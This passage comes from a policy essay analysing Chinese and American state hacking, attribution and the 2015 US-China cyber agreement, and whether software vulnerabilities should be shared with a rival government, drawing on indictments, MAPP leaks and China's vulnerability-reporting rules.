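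The hacking may also have moved somewhere FireEye couldn't see it. Segal noted at the time that unnamed officials had told the Washington Post in 2015 that the indictment of the army officers had shifted much of the work to the Ministry of State Security. Segal and Laskai build on this in one of their two explanations for what happened next. They suggest that the army's hackers were easier to detect and the ministry's were more skilled, so Beijing could promise to stop, get diplomatic credit for a change it already planned, and continue stealing with less risk of getting caught.

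These explanations can all be partly true. The indictment may have embarrassed the army when Xi already wanted it to prepare for war, and the ministry may have taken over its hacking. The promise is the least likely cause of the decline, because it came last.

### How the agreement came apart

The first public sign that the agreement might be failing came in November 2017, when the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the GPS company Trimble for commercial gain. The sign was ambiguous because the agreement bound governments, so charging a company's employees did not amount to accusing China of breaking it.

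The US Trade Representative's office made that accusation the following March, in its findings under Section 301, a trade law that lets the United States impose tariffs in response to unfair practices. The findings helped justify the tariffs on Chinese goods. The State Department was more cautious. In July 2018 it said only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment and might seek more dialogue, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018).

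In November the trade office added that Chinese hacking had increased in "frequency and sophistication" since March, as FreightWaves' *USTR* reported. It based this partly on a security company's figures showing a sharp rise in attacks on manufacturers. Such figures have the same weaknesses as FireEye's, and the office was using them to defend tariffs it had already recommended.

Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official and former White House cyber coordinator, made a more credible charge the same month. Asked whether China was violating the agreement, he said "We think they are", but added that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters. He dated the change to "the last year" (Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*). Joyce offered no public proof, but he is more believable because he admitted that attacks were still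 well down, which did not help his case.

The most detailed evidence came with the charges Rosenstein announced in December 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the two men belonged to APT10, a group that worked with the Ministry of State Security's Tianjin bureau and used service providers to reach the providers' clients. The hackers installed malware disguised as ordinary system files on a provider's machines, then stole administrators' passwords and used them to enter the clients' networks. They packed the data they wanted into encrypted archives and moved it through another client's computers before sending it out. The victims were in at least 12 countries and included a bank, a biotechnology firm, a mining company and a drilling company.

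If these allegations are true, the decline FireEye recorded is weaker evidence that China hacked less. The campaign had begun by 2014, about when FireEye's numbers started to fall, and continued into 2018. Breaking into one provider gives hackers access to many clients, and they are hard to spot because they use a trusted contractor's passwords. China could therefore have stolen more while FireEye counted fewer break-ins. The allegations are the best evidence that part of the decline was a move to quieter methods.

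The allegations are weaker evidence that China broke the agreement. Drilling and mining companies are hard to explain as national-security targets, but the same hackers also took personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, which the agreement allowed. The department named no Chinese company that had received stolen data, so the commercial motive is unproven. No court has tested the allegations either.

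Other officials were more cautious than Rosenstein. On the same day, the secretaries of state and homeland security said only that the United States was "concerned" that the hacking violated China's commitments (Pompeo and Nielsen, 2018, *Joint Statement*). Britain, which had its own 2015 agreement with China, blamed "elements of the Chinese government" for not upholding it (UK government, *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*). That wording left open whether Xi had approved the hacking or had failed to control it. Beijing rejected the allegations and accused Washington of "fabricating facts" (Klein, *China accused by US and allies of 'massive hacking campaign'*).

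In July 2021 the United States and its allies blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security for breaking into Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, before Microsoft had fixed the flaws. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) reported that the attack compromised tens of thousands of computers and networks. The statement didn't accuse China of breaking the 2015 agreement, though people often cite it that way. It called the attack "cyber espionage operations" and didn't say it was meant to help Chinese companies.

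The accusation of breach concerned a separate case. On the same day, American prosecutors announced charges against four other hackers linked to the ministry for stealing Ebola vaccine research and other secrets. The White House said that much of this activity was at odds with China's commitments, and the U.S. Department of Justice accused China of "flagrant disregard" for them. The alleged hacking took place between 2011 and 2018, so the 2021 charges are further evidence about the period of the supposed lull rather than evidence of a new breach.

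Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand joined Washington in linking the ministry to the Exchange attack, but NATO only "acknowledged" its members' statements, according to The China Project's *U.S. and allies accuse China of 'malicious cyber activity'*. Zhao Lijian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the accusation a politically motivated smear and said the published details were not "a complete chain of evidence" (Bloomberg News' *China denies Microsoft hack, says U.S. and allies ganging up*).

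The order of events leaves it unclear why the hacking resumed. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing saw little to gain from honoring the agreement after the Trump administration restricted Chinese investment and imposed tariffs. But the administration cited Chinese hacking as a reason for the tariffs, and the "last year" Joyce referred to began before most of them took effect. Burke adds that Xi may have seen the agreement as a personal promise to Obama that lapsed when Obama left office. That would fit with hacking resuming in 2017, but no Chinese official has said that Xi saw the agreement this way.

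### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The hacking that now worries American officials most has little to do with trade secrets. Volt Typhoon, the group in the allies' May 2023 advisory, got into the networks of American infrastructure operators, such as power and water companies, and stayed there. Chinese agencies dispute that the group is Chinese. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, which American officials revealed in 2024, hackers took call records from telephone companies and were particularly interested in people in government and politics.

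Neither campaign clearly breached the 2015 agreement. Access to a water company's network gives no Chinese firm a competitive advantage. It would be useful for cutting off the water during a war or a crisis, but the agreement did not forbid preparing to do that. Call records are ordinary material for spies, and the NSA has collected them in enormous quantities. Hackers inside a telephone company could also steal its trade secrets, which might be a breach. The United Nations report that the two presidents welcomed does discourage states from damaging each other's critical infrastructure, but keeping access to a network without disrupting it doesn't cause that damage.

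China allegedly targeted American infrastructure before the 2015 agreement. In July 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had targeted 23 American gas pipeline operators between 2011 and 2013. Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, compared the United States to a thief shouting "stop thief".

Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon damaged trust more than the theft of trade secrets had. A company can survive losing a design, but hidden access to the electricity supply looks like preparation for an attack. After 2023, an American warning to China about a flaw in power-station software might have reached hackers who were already inside American power companies' networks. American officials would have had that worry even if China had kept its promise about trade secrets, which weakens Washington's explanation.

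FireEye's monthly series ends in May 2016, and the main official judgments since then don't include figures that would extend it. In May 2024 the USTR repeated its finding that China had "conducted and supported" break-ins to steal American companies' secrets, but didn't say how many. The intelligence agencies' 2025 and 2026 assessments rank China as the most active threat to American networks or infrastructure, but the rankings don't show whether Chinese hacking has risen or fallen. The August 2026 warning about QTFY shows that American agencies still see serious Chinese hacking, and none of this evidence suggests that it has returned to its low 2016 level.

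Even a good count would be hard to compare with FireEye's. The Exchange attack could count as one operation or as tens of thousands of compromises, and a break-in at a service provider could count as one compromise or as one per client. Depending on the counting method, the same hackers' activity could appear to have grown a hundredfold since 2014 or not at all.

### How much compliance, and for how long

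China probably complied in part for about two years, from late 2015 to late 2017. The end date comes from Joyce, who put the deterioration no earlier than about a year before November 2018, even though he had access to classified evidence and an interest in accusing China. Segal and Laskai write of a "three-year hiatus", which is too long because the hacking they were describing had already resumed.

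If the American indictments are accurate, China complied only in part, because two groups linked to the Ministry of State Security kept stealing business secrets throughout those years. American intelligence officials reported in 2018 that most of the Chinese operations they detected against private industry targeted defence contractors or technology and communications firms. Many of those targets fall in a grey area, because Beijing could say it was spying on them for its armed forces.

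The causes of the decline are harder to establish than its size, but they do predict different things.

| Cause | Where break-ins should have fallen | What the Ministry of State Security's hackers should have done |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 promise | At companies, from late 2015 | Cut back along with the army |
| Indictments and the threat of sanctions | Mostly at American targets, from mid-2014 | Carried on, or taken over the army's work |
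| Xi's reorganisation and anti-corruption drive | At all kinds of target and in all countries, gradually | Carried on much as before |
| A move to stealthier methods | Nowhere, although victims would have detected fewer | Become busier |

FireEye published one line for all victims and all groups, so its chart can test only the dates in the table. Splitting the same 262 compromises by country, kind of victim and the hackers' likely employer would test most of the table. Investigators have also had ten years to find break-ins from 2015 and 2016 that were unknown when FireEye published. Adding any they found to the months when they happened might show that the dip was much shallower.

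The most direct evidence would be the orders that Chinese hackers received in 2014 and 2015. The NSA may have some of them, but publishing them would show China how the agency got them.

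## Can an incident be reported without an accusation?

Most public information about Chinese hacking comes from indictments, trade findings or joint statements by allies that accuse someone. But a warning can be useful without an accusation, since a hospital can block a hostile server without knowing who rents it. If the structural explanation is right, rivals should share this kind of information more readily than information that incriminates a government. Whether they can separate the two depends on how investigators decide who is to blame.

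### How investigators name a culprit

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three layers: technical (how the intruders got in), operational (what kind of operation it was and what sort of group could have run it), and strategic (who was responsible, and why). Investigators move back and forth between the layers, and they become less certain as they move from technical questions towards political ones.

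Investigators usually start with an indicator, such as a suspicious file, then reconstruct the commands the intruders typed and the data they looked for. The code in one operation discovered in 2014 contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggests spying more than theft. Hackers reuse servers to save money, so a server can link one intrusion to another. Their working hours are also a clue to where they are. According to American prosecutors, the Chinese army officers indicted in 2014 switched off their servers' check-ins at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Hackers can easily fake their hours or the language in their code, but investigators still use both.

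At the operational layer, analysts group intrusions that share tools, servers and types of victim, and work out what each one required. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, had to be tested on centrifuges of the same model, which very few governments could obtain. But security companies group intrusions differently, so one company may report a single campaign where another reports two.

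Investigators can sometimes identify a person within a hacking group. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike started with a hacker's online nickname, "cpyy", and found a real name in website registration data. He then found the man's online photo album, where a folder called "office" showed military hats and a building in Shanghai, and matched the building to the headquarters of an army unit. This evidence is unusually good because outsiders can check it, but it shows only where the man worked. Somebody still has to judge whether his superiors ordered the hacking.

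That last judgment is the political one, and traces on a computer rarely settle it. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that a few Shia activists in Saudi Arabia attacked the national oil company. The investigators might assume that Iran gave the order, even if they found no evidence of it.

The QTFY case involves the same step. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026), the hackers worked for a company in Nanjing, and their victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. The department's description of the group as "state-sponsored" turns these findings about a company and its targets into a charge against China.

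### Why the best evidence stays secret

Evidence about who ordered an intrusion usually comes from spying. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Moonlight Maze, a case in which investigators found intruders in the networks of the Pentagon, NASA and the Energy Department in 1998. The case initially overwhelmed the FBI. The Pentagon then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead photographs of suspected buildings, which might show whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. These sources, rather than the traces on the victims' machines, allowed the Americans to conclude with reasonable confidence that the Russian government was responsible. Publishing them at the time would have revealed which buildings the Americans suspected.

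Governments therefore tend to publish their conclusion and withhold much of the evidence. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, described a destructive attack on the Saudi oil company and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, leaving his audience to make the connection. The 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers gave far more detail about victims, dates and stolen files, but less forensic detail than the security company Mandiant had published about the same army unit 15 months earlier.

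Rid and Buchanan want governments to release more details because they make an accusation more credible, let other experts correct it and help other organisations defend themselves. But their own examples show that an accuser can lose track of the hackers. When the Russian security company Kaspersky exposed a Spanish-language spying operation in February 2014, the hackers dismantled it within an hour. After Mandiant's report, the Chinese unit's known activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after publication. Potential victims gained some time, but anyone who had been secretly watching those hackers had to find them again.

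This is the disclosure dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe. The accused government's demand for proof doesn't help outsiders judge the case, because it would ask for proof whether or not it was guilty.

### China's own accusations

For years China's leading security companies did not independently attribute hacking inside China to the United States, according to SentinelOne, an American security company that reviewed Chinese claims in 2024. It says this changed after the allies jointly condemned the Microsoft Exchange attack in July 2021. From early 2022, Chinese state media published English-language articles to accompany reports by the country's security companies and agencies. SentinelOne counted two Global Times articles that mentioned the NSA in 2021, both complaints about global capitalists. In 2022 the newspaper mentioned the agency 24 times in connection with hacking.

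One of China's accusations in 2022 was that the NSA had broken into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does defence research. China's national CERT later said that American attacks on universities, research institutes and defence contractors had intensified after that accusation, according to Chinascope's *Chinese Report Reveals US Intelligence Cyberattacks on Chinese Defense Contractors*.

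In April 2025 the accusations extended to individuals when police in Harbin put three alleged NSA operatives on a wanted list over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games that February, according to *Three NSA agents wanted by Harbin Police over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025) in the state-run China Daily. The police blamed the NSA's hacking unit and said it had probably used artificial intelligence. They also alleged that the attackers had activated "pre-installed backdoors" in Microsoft Windows, according to TechRadar's *Chinese police accuse NSA of 'advanced' cyberattacks*. Naming suspects made the announcement resemble an American indictment, but the police did not explain how they had obtained the names, Newsday reported. China said it had also raised the matter with the United States, according to *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* (Chen, Master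 and Lee).

The National Time Service Center case followed in October. According to Fortune (2025), the Ministry of State Security alleged that in 2022 the NSA had exploited flaws in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from the centre's staff, and had later used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons". The NSA told Fox News that it "does not confirm nor deny" such allegations. This is a standard answer for an intelligence agency, and the NSA would presumably give it whether or not it had broken in, which explains why Beijing complains of getting no response.

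The accusations have continued in 2026. An unnamed expert told Feng in August that a group called NightEagle, which the expert said came from the United States, had been stealing from Chinese chip, quantum-computing and AI organisations, including emails from one victim for almost a year. The expert described another group that had reached government offices by first breaking into their contractors. Neither description included evidence that would let an outsider connect the group to an American agency.

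### Whose evidence is worse?

SentinelOne mainly criticises Chinese accusers for not publishing the technical data that Western security companies treat as a minimum. Until 2023, it found, they mostly recycled leaked American documents. A Chinese industry group's 2023 review of American hacking had nearly 150 citations, fewer than a third of them to Chinese security companies. Then the accusers began making claims with even less evidence. In July 2023 the head of a Chinese security company accused the United States of hacking earthquake sensors in Wuhan, supposedly based on a report by a government virus-response centre and the company 360. SentinelOne could not find the report on either organisation's website.

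SentinelOne's criticism is damaging, but it doesn't show that the accusations are false. SentinelOne thinks that China's secrecy laws probably stop the companies from publishing what they have, and that the companies held reports back because of policy, not a lack of skill. The criticism also predates the Harbin and time-service cases, so it doesn't cover them.

Beijing makes the same complaint about Washington, and the complaint is stronger when governments are compared with governments, since Panetta's speech would also have failed SentinelOne's test. SentinelOne compares a Chinese ministry's claims with reports from private Western companies, which can publish what they find on their clients' machines without exposing a spy.

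Even so, American claims are easier to check than Chinese ones. In the QTFY case the Justice Department unsealed court documents, and a court had to authorise the seizure of the hackers' internet domains, although that is a much weaker test than a trial. Outsiders can also check some American claims against the work of companies such as Mandiant and CrowdStrike. Few Chinese claims come with anything comparable. Better evidence from both sides would help third countries decide whom to believe, but it would do little to increase sharing between the two governments, because China already knows which Chinese hackers work for it.

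### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

China responded to the Volt Typhoon allegations with accusations of its own. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published a series of reports arguing that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group, and that American agencies had invented the Chinese connection to get money from Congress. TechRadar notes that Chinese accusers also described the group as a CIA asset. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. An article from DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, treats the reports as disinformation built from technical evidence, and urges governments to correct such claims quickly and quietly.

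Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's Foreign Ministry, reportedly took a different line in private. At a half-day meeting with Biden administration officials in Geneva in December 2024, he indicated that the infrastructure hacks resulted from American military support for Taiwan, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025). The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* says this startled the Americans, who were used to hearing Chinese officials blame a criminal outfit.

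"Admission" is probably too strong a word. The Journal called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, and said that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. Its sources were anonymous and were describing a rival's words. Wang could have meant that China was behind the intrusions, or that Americans who arm Taiwan should expect trouble, without saying from whom. Neither government had commented publicly when CPO Magazine covered the story.

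If the Americans understood Wang correctly, he privately conveyed a motive that his ministry was denying in public, which lends some support to private channels. But his message was political and contained nothing that a water company could use to find the intruders. The conversation also reached a newspaper within about four months, so Chinese officials have reason to expect that frank remarks in future private meetings will become public too.

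### When the culprit is a criminal

The two governments have had more success when China could treat the hacker as a criminal. In December 2010, Chinese authorities detained a Chinese national after a long investigation by NASA's inspector general. The hacker had compromised seven NASA systems, many of which held export-restricted technical data. Krebs on Security (2015) cited the case to show that the better-known arrests of 2015 were not the first of their kind.

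Those arrests came a week or two before Xi's visit to Washington. American officials had given China a list of hackers suspected of stealing secrets for Chinese state-run companies. According to a source quoted by the Las Vegas Review-Journal, the officials said "We need to know that you're serious" and "Round them up." China arrested a handful of people. This is the clearest case of one government acting on incident information from the other, although China acted under the threat of sanctions and before the 2015 agreement existed.

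The hackers China arrested may not have been ordinary criminals. The Brookings commentary *Does America want China arresting hackers?* points out that the Americans had accused them of state-sponsored economic espionage. They might have been contractors who made convenient scapegoats, or soldiers whom Beijing could describe as rogues. An arrest let China satisfy the Americans without admitting that the state had done anything wrong, but it could also make other hackers for hire wary of working for the government.

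China soon used the same label for a much more sensitive case. In December 2015, as ministers from the two countries met in Washington, China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported that an investigation had found the theft of American personnel records to be criminal and not state-sponsored. Xinhua didn't say who had investigated or whether the Americans agreed, according to Reuters' *Hacking of U.S. government was criminal, not state-sponsored* (2015). China had reportedly arrested some of the hackers, but an American official told the Washington Post that nobody knew whether they were "the guilty parties", SC Magazine reported. Calling the theft criminal made it possible to discuss the breach at all, but it may also have ended discussion of who had ordered it.

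Fraud and ransomware should be easier to report. The culprits want money, both countries have victims, and the Chinese police already pursue such people for their own reasons. In the summer of 2015 they arrested about 15,000 suspects in 7,400 cases, including text-message thefts and a fake investment site. The arrests show that the police were able to act, but the Brookings commentary notes that the victims were Chinese, so the cases don't show whether the police would do the same for Americans.

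Even here, a refusal to help can reveal who is behind an operation. The Brookings commentary gives a hypothetical in which China discovers ten hacking campaigns and asks the United States for help with all of them. American officials recognise eight as crimes. One of the others involves human-rights communications, and the last is a secret American operation against the Chinese military. If the officials help with only the eight crimes, China can identify the human-rights case by its victims and will conclude that the remaining campaign is American.

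To reduce China's confidence to one in five, the United States would also have to refuse four of the eight criminal cases, so that the secret operation was one of five unexplained refusals. Four gangs would then go free to protect one operation. China would face the same problem with American requests, and probably more often if its agencies hire companies that also work for themselves. Rid and Buchanan suggest that growing cybercrime might push unfriendly states towards police cooperation, but that this cooperation would make state espionage harder to hide. An intelligence service might therefore want to limit how much the police cooperate.

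### Leaving out the name

Some useful reports do not name a culprit. In 2013 Kaspersky described two spying operations, Miniduke and Icefog, without identifying a suspect or even a suspected country. The hackers shut down both operations anyway. Defenders got the technical details they needed, and Kaspersky did not have to persuade anyone about who was responsible.

Governments often combine incident reports with accusations. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) joined the FBI and others in publishing advice on an intrusion campaign, with "Chinese Government-linked" in the title. The advice covers malicious files and ways of disguising network traffic. It would be as useful to a Chinese hospital as to an American one, but no Chinese official could easily recommend it. In its time-service accusation, the Ministry of State Security blamed the NSA and described the flaws in a phone's messaging service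 but did not name the brand, so its post was little use to other owners of the phone.

A government can also warn of a danger without alleging an attack. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads that ministry, named two American AI models as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking but did not accuse anyone of using them against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). His warning was general, though, and he placed it in a list of risks that began with threats to the Communist Party's political security.

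A report that doesn't name a culprit can still be unsafe to send, because the recipient's own hackers may have carried out the intrusion. How much a message reveals depends largely on the kind of information it contains.

| Message to the rival | What the sender must know about the culprit | What it can reveal anyway |
|---|---|---|
| "This published flaw is being exploited" | Nothing | Very little |
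| The fingerprint of a malicious file | Nothing | That somebody has found the file |
| "A criminal gang is preparing to attack hospitals" | That it is a gang and not a government | Perhaps a source inside the gang |
| "Who rents this server in your country?" | Where the server is | Which intrusion the sender is investigating, and how far it has got |

The 2015 agreement covered only the request about a server, which is the closest of the four to an accusation.

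## Does shared security information help the rival attack?

Anyone who understands a software flaw well enough to block attacks on it knows most of what they need to exploit it. Unpatched vulnerabilities are therefore the riskiest incident information to give a rival, and the US government's case for withholding information is strongest for them. Whether that case is sound depends on how much of what Americans share with Chinese defenders reaches Chinese spies, and how much the spies gain from it.

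How much an attacker gains depends on timing. Hardly anyone can use a flaw that only one researcher has found, and nobody can use it once every customer has installed the software maker's patch. The dangerous period is in between, when more and more people know about the flaw and most machines still have it. This period continues after the patch is released, because attackers can compare the old and new software to see what the maker changed. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, from November 2026, warns that an attacker can now turn a flaw into a working exploit, the code that breaks in, within hours. Yet 38% of critical exposures from the company's monthly update remain unpatched for more than five days.

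### Microsoft's early warnings

The best test of sharing flaws with Chinese organisations is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Since 2008, Microsoft has sent security firms around the world technical details of flaws before each monthly update, so that their products can block attacks before customers install the patch. It sometimes includes proof-of-concept code, a program that shows the flaw can be exploited. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, may not sell hacking tools and must report on the protections they build. Under the programme's older rules, new members received the information 24 hours before the update and experienced members received it five days before.

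The programme leaked in 2012. That March, attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop feature appeared in public, and Microsoft (2012) acknowledged that the code seemed to match what members had received. The researcher who found the flaw had given his work to the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws on to software makers, and the Initiative denied leaking it. SecurityWeek reported that the code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it. Microsoft did not accuse the firm of working for the Chinese state. Customers who had installed the patch were already safe from the attack code.

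Two later attacks did far more damage, but the evidence of a leak is weaker. Lawfare compares the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, which the United States and its allies blamed on hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security, with a 2025 attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. In both cases, Microsoft learned of serious flaws, prepared patches and gave MAPP members some details. Hackers began using the flaws in the days before the patches came out.

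Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, who said Microsoft notified members of its Active Protections Program (MAPP) about the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025. Childs thought the most likely explanation was that "someone in the MAPP program used that information to create the exploits", and noted that most of the attack traffic came from China. But the traffic is poor evidence of a leak, because it doesn't show how the attackers learned of the flaw. They might have found it themselves or stolen the information from someone outside the programme. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak, not that it had confirmed one.

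The SharePoint flaws themselves clearly caused harm. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a group that used them to install ransomware, so they were used for more than spying. CyberScoop reported that four of the ten flaws attackers targeted most routinely in 2025 were in SharePoint.

In July 2025, without waiting for proof, Microsoft cut back what it told members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. A spokesman confirmed the change that August in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reported that those members would get general written descriptions instead of proof-of-concept code. By July 2026, Microsoft's published rules gave them six hours' notice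 and no code, while trusted members elsewhere still got five days. Microsoft kept Chinese companies as members, and its June 2026 list of partners included Alibaba, Baidu, Antiy and at least seven other Chinese firms.

A rough calculation shows how much the shorter notice reduces the exposure from a leak. Suppose 1,000 servers have a flaw, a member leaks it immediately, and attackers can use it at once. Suppose also that customers patch at a steady rate, leaving 38% of the servers unpatched five days after the patch is released. Counting one vulnerable server for one day as a "server-day", those five days involve about 3,450 server-days of exposure. A leak adds the following exposure.

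| Notice before the patch | Extra server-days of exposure | Increase over the first five days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | 5,000 | 145% |
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 29% |
| Six hours | 250 | 7% |

The table understates the harm of a leak, because server owners have no patch to install during those extra days. Still, limiting Chinese security firms to six hours' notice removes most of the danger. It also removes most of the benefit, because they have only those six hours to build a protection that some foreign competitors have had five days to work on, and they start from a vaguer description. Microsoft's approach is now close to the best option in the hypothetical warning about power stations, which was to tell the rival only once the fix was ready.

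### China's 48-hour rule

The reporting requirement behind Microsoft's decision comes from rules on software flaws that China's internet regulator, police ministry and industry ministry jointly issued in July 2021. The rules took effect that September. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government, and many later accounts describe the rules the same way.

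*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a commentary from a Chinese law firm, explains that the two-day deadline applies only to companies that provide hardware or software and learn of a flaw in their own products. They must report the flaw to the industry ministry's information-sharing platform. A company that merely operates a network must repair the flaw promptly, and the rules only encourage everyone else to report. A provider that breaks the rules faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $8,000 to $80,000 at the time) if it refuses to correct the violation or causes serious harm by it.

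The narrow duty still covers many flaws in practice. A researcher who finds one in somebody else's product will normally tell the maker, because only the maker can fix it, and the maker then has two days to tell the ministry. The researcher may not publish the flaw before a fix exists unless the authorities agree, and may not give unpublished details to anyone overseas except the product's maker. Schneier interpreted the overseas restriction as a way to block the trade in hacking tools. It would also stop a Chinese security company from warning CISA about an unpatched flaw in software used by an American power company, although the security company could still warn the software's maker.

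Some of this is ordinary good practice. Researchers elsewhere also usually give a maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and Dmitri Alperovitch told The Record, in *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, that the rules put some of those customs into law. But he called the two-day reporting requirement "the most troubling part". Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, warned other governments not to copy it, because collecting unpatched flaws in one place creates a very attractive target for foreign spies. The rules are still in force, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) list them in *Cybersecurity 2026* among the regulations that companies in China must follow.

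### The penalty over Log4j

The ministry soon suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, for six months because the company had not reported a severe software flaw to it. The flaw was in Log4j, free software that an enormous number of programs use to keep records of their activity. Chen Zhaojun, an Alibaba Cloud engineer, found it and told Log4j's developers at the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, on 24 November 2021. The ministry heard about it from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

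The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported that the suspension was not a fine and that the ministry published no statement explaining it. The newspaper noted that membership of the platform counts as official recognition of a company's skill, so a company that loses it could also lose business. In *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*, Global Times stressed that the ministry learned of the flaw 15 days after Alibaba Cloud detected it.

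On Duan and Xie's reading, the two-day deadline did not obviously apply to Alibaba, because Apache made Log4j. The ministry could have replied that it did apply, because Alibaba's own products contained the software. Other Chinese companies still had good reason to report everything quickly, even if the rule did not require it. Apache had a patch out by 6 December. If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days, the Chinese government would have known about one of the most dangerous flaws of the decade for ten days before anyone could install the patch.

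### Where the reports go

Washington worries mainly that China will use the flaws reported to its industry ministry for purposes other than fixing them. In *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced who else sees the reports. The 2021 rules require the ministry to pass them to the police and to China's national CERT. The CERT shares its own vulnerability database with technical partners, including a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, a company that has worked for the Chinese army and a university centre that researches both attack and defence.

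Cary and Del Rosso established that route from published rules and membership lists. They only inferred that organisations with ties to hacking use the reports, arguing that these organisations "would be negligent" if they did not. That is a reasonable guess about any intelligence service.

The Ministry of State Security also gets flaws more directly, through a separate database that 151 Chinese security companies had signed up to support by 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that these companies must together employ at least 1,190 people to look for flaws and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. These figures are required minimums and don't show how many flaws the companies actually submitted.

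Evidence that Chinese hackers use the reports is thinner. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found a statistical pattern suggesting that the ministry delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. Historical data was later removed from the ministry's database. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, flaws for which no patch yet exists, and thought the new rules were a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concluded that the fears about the rules had "likely been realised". Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data doesn't make a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government, which is probably true, but the public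 evidence doesn't prove it.

The access may be enough to stop an American official from sharing a flaw. China's national CERT is CISA's obvious counterpart, and it shares a database with an office of the ministry that Washington accuses of hacking. Nobody outside China knows whether a flaw that a foreign government sent in confidence would end up in that database. In the earlier hypothetical, a 10% chance of misuse was enough to make silence the better choice, and it would be hard to persuade an American official that the real chance is lower.

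The Chinese system may also help defenders. If security companies can read all the reports, they can write rules to detect attacks on a flaw before the vendor has fixed it, which American companies often can't do. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the security companies in China's system have this access.

### What the United States keeps

American agencies also keep some software flaws secret so they can use them for hacking. They decide which ones through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the government created in 2010 and kept secret until 2014. Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the procedure in the process's original charter. An agency that finds an unpatched flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends whether to disclose it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies,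 which then have five days to say how disclosure would affect their work. If the agencies can't agree, they vote. An agency that has to disclose a flaw has seven business days to do so. If the process's review board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the decision each year, or sooner if criminals or foreign hackers start using the flaw.

The board includes the CIA, the NSA and Cyber Command as well as the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and State. The charter, revised in 2017, favours disclosing a flaw unless an agency can show an "overriding interest" in using it. Because the charter is a policy rather than a law, a president can change it.

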